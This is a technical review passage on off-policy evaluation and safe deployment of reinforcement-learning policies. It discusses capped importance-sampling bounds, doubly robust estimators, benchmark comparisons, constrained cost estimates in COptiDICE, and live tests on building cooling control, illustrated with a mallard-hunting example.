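In the mallard problem, a 20-year run can have a weight of about a trillion, so the weighted return could reach 2.2 × 10¹³ even with yearly rewards between 0 and 1. A margin of 1 at 95% confidence would require about 7 × 10²⁶ runs. The inequality is correct but useless here because it allows for the largest possible weight.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, removed this dependence by capping the weighted returns. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. If Y is the capped return and V its sample variance, the bound is:

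value ≥ mean of Y − 7c · ln(2/δ) / [3(n−1)] − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n)

A high threshold c increases the penalty, while a low one discards too much of the return. The inequality requires a threshold fixed in advance, so the researchers choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

They tested this on 100,000 simulated runs of a simplified Mountain Car with 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, although the true value cannot be negative. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703. Capping the weighted returns raised the bound to 0.154, with the best threshold around 100.

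Capping the weights would not help much in the mallard problem. With a threshold of 100, the capped weights average about 0.02 instead of 1, so the lower bound could hardly exceed 0.02 however good heavy hunting was. A threshold of about 17 million would retain a little over half of the weight, but the manager would then need about 1.4 billion 20-year runs to reduce the penalty for the threshold to 0.1.

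If the target policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took, the weighted average leaves out the runs containing them. This has the same effect as giving those runs the worst possible return, so the capped lower bound is still valid, though it may be very low. An upper bound computed from the same average would not be guaranteed to hold.

Wrong behaviour probabilities are more dangerous. Suppose the hunting season had opened with probability 0.25 each year, not the 0.2 recorded in the manager's files. The 20-year weights would then average about 31 instead of 1, and the supposed lower bound could be far above the true value.

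The bound also concerns only the policy's value, and a policy with a high value may still do very badly in some runs. UnO, a method by Niekum, da Silva and colleagues, gives high-confidence bounds on other features of the return's distribution, including its variance and quantiles. From a lower bound on the 5% quantile, for example, a manager could say with high confidence that at least 95% of runs would return no less than that bound.

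### Deploy only if the lower bound is high enough

A lower bound on a policy's return can determine whether the policy is deployed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that works this way. The user chooses a minimum return, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one promising policy and the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on its return. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm outputs the policy. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found", which may mean only that there was too little data.

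Keeping the test data separate matters because every additional test is another chance to approve a bad policy. If someone tested twenty bad policies at the 5% level and the errors were independent, the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 64%.

Thomas and colleagues had already shown in their 2015 evaluation paper how much data such a decision might take. They built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, where each run covered 20 decisions about which advertisement to show a visitor. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one about 0.086. With two million runs from the current policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just above the current policy's figure. They noted that so small a guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. Three million more runs raised the bound to 0.0803.

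The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting data on this scale was feasible. But collecting two million separate 20-year records of mallards would take 40 million years.

Approximate methods can work with less data. Thomas and colleagues also tried Student's t-test, which assumes the sample mean is normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which estimates the mean's variability by resampling the data. They compared the methods on artificial data with a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the capped bound was never wrong, which shows how conservative it is. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, but its error rate can be higher on other distributions. They call algorithms that use either approximation "semi-safe".

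All three versions assume that the system will keep behaving as it did when the data were collected. If it changes, the stated probability is only approximate. Advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason, but a wildlife manager planning decades ahead cannot do the same if rainfall patterns shift.

In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) study problems with a single decision. They use bounds on worst-case performance to evaluate policies, choose among them and learn new ones.

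### Adding simulated runs to the data

If real runs are scarce, an analyst can train a model on them and use it to simulate more. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies how to do this without producing false confidence. Its DR-PPI method fits a model to half of the real data, runs the target policy in the model and averages the returns. It then uses the other half to correct this average by adding the difference between the reweighted real returns and the model's returns from the same starting states. It swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results.

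They compared 95% intervals in several simulated problems where they knew the true value:

| Problem and true value | Real data only, reweighted | Simulated data without DR-PPI's correction | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control, 2,746 | 1,595 to 3,133 | 2,804 to 2,890 (misses) | 1,600 to 3,101 |
| Sepsis treatment, −0.56 | −1.68 to −0.10 | −0.50 to −0.28 (misses) | −1.45 to −0.26 |

The uncorrected intervals in the table are the narrowest, and both exclude the true value. Extra simulated runs reduce random scatter but do not correct the model's errors. DR-PPI's intervals contain the true value but are only modestly narrower than those from real data alone, by about 25% for sepsis and 2% for inventory control. The table gives one interval per method for each problem, which is too few to show that a method's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

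A companion method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a particular starting state, such as one patient's condition. In a simulated robot-running task, the model alone predicted a return of 1,394 when the true value was 1,990, and CP-Gen's interval ran from 1,964 to 2,004. For inventory control, the true value was 2,849 and the interval ran from 322 to 4,825, which is too wide to support most decisions. CP-Gen also assumes that the policies and the system's dynamics change smoothly from state to state, so it requires Lipschitz conditions like those in the earlier bounds.

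DR-PPI's guarantee holds only in the limit of large data, and it requires known action probabilities and the same minimum coverage as the reweighting estimators of 2012. Mandyam and colleagues also cap the largest weights when necessary, at a level that grows with the square root of the number of samples. With 10,000 mallard runs, the cap could be about 100, which again retains only 2% of the weight. If the correction used plain trajectory weights, the model's contribution would largely cancel out and the whole interval would be near zero. Its lower end would still be a conservative bound, but its upper end could fall below the true value.

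## How far has later research made it possible to test a policy before deployment?

Later research has made it possible to rank candidate policies fairly reliably from recorded data, as long as they act much like the policy that collected the data. The large comparisons of 2020 and 2021 found much weaker results for candidates that differ more from that policy. Researchers have therefore combined the estimates with small numbers of real trials, deliberately high estimates of harm, and safety controls outside the policy.

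Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, cite Paduraru's thesis for the finding that model-based estimators often outperform the alternatives in practice, provided the data contain each combination of state and action often enough. In the 2012 workshop paper, however, the model-based estimator usually came second to normalised per-step weighting. Jiang and Li accepted the thesis as evidence about existing methods, but the citation does not show that it suggested their own estimator, which extends an earlier method for one-decision problems.

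### Correcting a model with weighted data

Jiang and Li distrust model-based estimates in large problems despite this record. When there are too many states to visit, an analyst has to assume something about the model's form, and the data generally can't show how much error a wrong assumption causes. Importance sampling avoids this bias, but its estimates scatter too widely over long horizons. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct it. For a run with k steps still to come, and without discounting, the estimate is:

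Dₖ = V̂ₖ(s) + [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] · [r + Dₖ₋₁ − Q̂ₖ(s,a)], with D₀ = 0

Here Q̂ₖ(s,a) is the model's prediction of the return after action a in state s, and V̂ₖ(s) is the average of these predictions under the target policy. The last bracket is the model's error on the recorded step, which is the reward at that step plus the corrected estimate for the rest of the run, minus the prediction. The calculation works backwards from the end of each run, and the final estimate is the average over runs.

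In the one-decision example from the earlier comparison, action A always earns 0.2, B always earns 0.6, and the target policy's true value is 0.52. Suppose a model fitted to other data estimates A's reward correctly but puts B's at 0.5. The model alone gives the policy a value of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44. Each record of B adds a correction of 4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.4, which raises the estimate by 0.04 when averaged over ten records.

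| Records | Plain weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 7 A, 3 B | 0.755 | 0.56 |
| 8 A, 2 B | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.285 | 0.48 |
| 10 A, no B | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Both estimators are right on average, but the doubly robust estimates vary much less because the large weights apply only to the model's errors. A worse model would make the estimates vary more but would not bias them, provided the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and the model is fitted to separate data. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the data in half and use each half in turn to fit the model and the other to evaluate the policy, as DR-PPI does.

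In tests on Mountain Car, with 5,000 runs of 100 steps, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both plain and normalised importance sampling for all four target policies. In a simulated sailing problem, normalised importance sampling was as accurate for two of the four policies. For a third policy, the doubly robust estimator was clearly more accurate than every other method, including the model alone.

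The correction removes only the scatter caused by the behaviour policy's choice of actions. The weights still multiply the scatter from chance events such as rain. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can avoid this when the state has to include the whole history. In the mallard problem, the average squared weight reaches billions within 20 years, so even a perfect model can't make the estimate usable if chance events still matter late in a run.

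Jiang and Li also used the estimator to decide whether to replace a policy in Mountain Car. They used a version of the lower-bound rule with a normal approximation instead of a strict guarantee. They blended the trained candidates with the behaviour policy in different proportions and scored each blend by its estimated value minus C standard errors.

The doubly robust version produced much larger improvements, mainly because importance sampling could not be used to approve policies very different from the old one. But most of the candidates were good, so caution did not help, and both methods did best with C set to 0. Jiang and Li then repeated the experiment with candidates trained to earn as little as possible. This time, lowering C made both methods less safe. With 5,000 runs, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same C.

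### Ranking candidate policies

At DeepMind, Paduraru worked on evaluating policies that neural networks had learned, in some cases from camera images. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset, can produce hundreds of candidates that differ only in settings such as network size or learning rate. Researchers usually choose among them by running each one, although offline learning is meant to avoid running untested policies.

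In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues tested whether recorded data could be used to evaluate policies without running them. They trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks, including moving objects with a robotic arm and steering a humanoid with 56 movable joints. They then ran each policy 100 times to estimate its actual value.

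They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network so that its prediction for each recorded state and action matches the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, assuming that the target policy chooses the next action. With a table in place of the network, this would amount to the model-based estimator of 2012. That estimator needed a preset default for missing actions, whereas the network generalises from similar cases, which can also produce wrong predictions.

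The results depended on how the policies were trained. One algorithm copied the recorded actions, and another copied them while favouring those with higher estimated values. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies from each of these algorithms with a correlation above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A third algorithm, D4PG, chose the actions with the highest estimated values, with no constraint to stay close to the data. On the humanoid tasks, its policies looked the best by those estimates but were the worst. Fitted Q-evaluation reduced the overestimation but still ranked these policies poorly.

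A good ranking doesn't require accurate values. If three policies are worth 10, 20 and 30 and the estimates are 50, 60 and 70, the ranking is perfect although every estimate is 40 too high. Someone could use these estimates to choose the best of the three policies, but anyone who needed a value of at least 40 would wrongly approve all of them.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021), which Paduraru co-authored, compared more estimators under two sets of conditions. In the favourable set, the data came from agents that had explored widely during training, and the candidate policies had learned from the same data. In the harder set, the data came from sources such as human demonstrations and random movement, and most candidates had learned separately. The researchers ran each policy at least 1,000 times to establish its value.

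The reported rank correlation is 0.69 in the favourable set and 0.25 in the harder one. If the estimates and true values follow a joint normal distribution, the estimator would put about 75% of pairs of policies in the right order in the favourable set and about 58% in the harder one, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the favourable set, fitted Q-evaluation and model-based estimators did much better than importance sampling. In the harder set, one version of fitted Q-evaluation still had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. On some tasks, a model-based estimator gave every policy a similar value. On others, fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, which is more dangerous before deployment because it can rank a bad policy first. No method performed reliably when the dataset changed, and none estimated values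 well in a maze task where a simulated four-legged robot had to plan its route.

*NeoRL* (2021) used conditions closer to those in industry, where data are limited and safety rules out highly exploratory policies. It concluded that offline evaluation "hardly helps" there. This finding is consistent with the gap between Fu and colleagues' two sets, since cautious data collection tends to produce poor coverage.

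### Testing since 2025

The figures from 2020 and 2021 describe the estimators of those years, and newer ones may do better. The way researchers test estimators has changed less. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) evaluates a newer method, which generates artificial runs, on tasks and policies from the 2021 benchmark. For each of the three simulated walking and running tasks, it uses ten target policies and runs of 768 steps, and it obtains each policy's true value by running the policy in the simulator.

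*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) still relies on simulation because ordinary records don't show what would have happened under a different action. Its tests are artificial or partly artificial, and in one, a simulator trained on real users' ratings supplies the rewards. Such tests can show which estimator is more accurate in the simulator, but they can't establish how large that estimator's error would be on a new system that behaves differently.

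The choice of settings also still matters. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares offline learning algorithms on 114 datasets and finds that the way researchers select settings can change which algorithm performs best, and that different collections of tasks can give conflicting rankings. The study does not compare estimators, but its findings make a single average score weak evidence for choosing a method on a new problem. Estimators have settings too, and Paine and colleagues had left open how to choose them without running the policies. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) continues the work on choosing between evaluation models.

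### Adding a few real trials

In many applications, a team can run a few policies before choosing one. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Paduraru also co-authored, presents a way to decide which policies to run.

The method treats the offline estimate and the real returns as noisy measurements of the same value, and gives more weight to the less noisy one. Suppose the offline estimate is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and returns from single runs have a standard deviation of 6. If the real runs average 4, the combined estimate is 8.5 after three runs and 5.5 after 27.

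The method also assumes that policies earn similar returns if they would take similar actions in the same recorded states, so a poor result for one policy lowers the estimates for similar ones. The next trial goes to the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for uncertainty, which means an untested policy can be chosen even if its estimate isn't the highest.

Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 or 200 candidate policies at a time. They measured regret, the difference in value between the best policy and the one selected. On the robotic-arm tasks, the method cut the regret from offline selection by more than half within 100 trials. Spreading the same trials evenly over the policies, without offline estimates, gave worse results than the offline estimates alone, because single runs varied so much.

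When an estimator ranked worse policies above better ones, ignoring its offline estimates could have worked better than starting from them. A few trials may therefore not be enough to correct a misleading estimate.

The researchers also used a physical robot arm that stacked objects of different shapes. In each experiment, they chose among 20 of 36 policies. Fitted Q-evaluation already ranked these policies very well, but the combined method selected better ones after fewer than 200 trials. Each trial consisted of one attempt with each of five groups of objects. The researchers then used the combined method to pick five of 69 saved versions of the best policy. All five outperformed the version in use by 1.55% to 4.95%.

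Real trials carry the risk that off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid. In the simulated tasks, at most 1.4% of the method's trials ran policies from the worst tenth, compared with 10% to 12% when trials were spread evenly. Even one such trial in seventy could be unacceptable if a bad policy can injure someone. The method relies on a separate system to prevent that harm. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that safety controls in the hardware would stop an unsafe run, and the method would then record a low return and tend to avoid that policy.

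The DeepMind papers continue the subject of the doctoral thesis, but their references do not show that it influenced them. Neither Paine and colleagues nor Konyushkova and colleagues cite it. Fu and colleagues cite Paduraru's 2007 master's thesis for model-based evaluation.

### Why a high expected return does not show that a policy is safe

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of expected return would not show whether a policy is safe. The reward may omit the harm, as the mallard reward omits the birds' survival. A large gain may also outweigh a harm that the reward does include. Suppose a robot's current policy earns 100 per run and breaks nothing, while a faster policy earns 120 but breaks something worth 50 in one run out of ten. The faster policy still ranks higher, with an expected return of 115.

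*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) separates the two quantities by using a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. In the paper's simulated control tasks, a step costs 1 if it breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, so an average cost of 0.1 means the policy breaks the rule in one step out of ten. Because the limit applies to the average, a very bad run is still possible.

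Evaluation errors matter more for the cost than for the reward. An algorithm can often find a better policy if its reward estimates rank policies correctly. But it has to compare the estimated cost with a fixed limit, so if the estimate is too low, the algorithm can accept a policy that exceeds the limit. Optimisation increases this risk because it can favour policies whose costs happen to be underestimated from the data.

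COptiDICE estimates how much more or less often each state and action would occur under a new policy than in the data, and uses these ratios to reweight the recorded costs without multiplying weights over a whole run. It then shifts weight towards the records that make the estimated cost as high as possible, while staying within a set distance ε of the original data and consistent with how states follow one another. The policy has to keep this upper estimate below the cost limit.

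A simplified example leaves out the ratios and the condition on how states follow one another. Suppose 8% of the records have a cost of 1, the rest have none, and the limit is 0.1. The ordinary estimate is 0.08, so the policy passes. If ε limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions of the data to 0.01, the share of records with a cost can rise to about 12.1%. The upper estimate is then about 0.121, so the policy fails.

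Lee and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, only the version with the upper estimate generally met the limit. Staying close to the data helps with reward, but it was harmful here because the recorded behaviour broke the limit. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.09, fitting a model and optimising within it still led to severe violations on small datasets. The extra caution of the upper estimate reduced the reward when data were scarce.

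In simulated walking and other control tasks, the version that used the ordinary cost estimate often exceeded the limit, and using the upper estimate reduced violations. The upper estimate adds a safety margin but doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay within the limit, because the user chooses ε and the estimate is calculated as if the visit ratios were known, although the algorithm has to estimate them from the same data.

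### Evaluation on live cooling systems

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments in which a learned policy controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, the policy could change 12 settings, such as the target temperature of the chilled water. It was rewarded for using less energy, subject to limits on conditions in the plant.

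A group of neural networks learned from records of earlier building operation. For each possible action, they predicted the average power use over a fixed period and the highest or lowest value each measurement subject to a limit would reach. They were trained on what had happened after similar actions, when the earlier controllers made the later decisions. The system thus avoided estimating the new policy's long-term value from old data. Luo and colleagues gave several reasons for this choice, including the known problems of off-policy training on fixed datasets.

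At each step the system considered 100,000 permitted actions and rejected those likely to break a limit. Like COptiDICE, it added a margin to the prediction, here a multiple of the disagreement between the networks. If the predicted maximum temperature was 9.6 degrees, the disagreement 0.3 and the limit 10, the system would allow the action with a multiple of 1 and reject it with a multiple of 2. It usually chose a remaining action with low predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement, but sometimes it explored a less certain one.

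Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter works only if the predictions are right, and they made manual adjustments when necessary. The building's management system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. The researchers retrained the networks every day with the latest data, so the evaluation increasingly drew on data from the learned policy's own actions.

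To measure the savings, they compared the learned policy with the building's existing controller in live operation. In one method, they alternated the two daily so that both faced similar weather. The learned policy used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. Such a comparison suits cooling because energy use responds quickly and a poor day is usually reversible. A wildlife manager can't alternate hunting policies like this because a year of heavy hunting leaves fewer birds for the following year of light hunting.

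*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the project as evidence from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also describes a further safeguard, which returns control to the existing controller if the learned policy finds no safe action.
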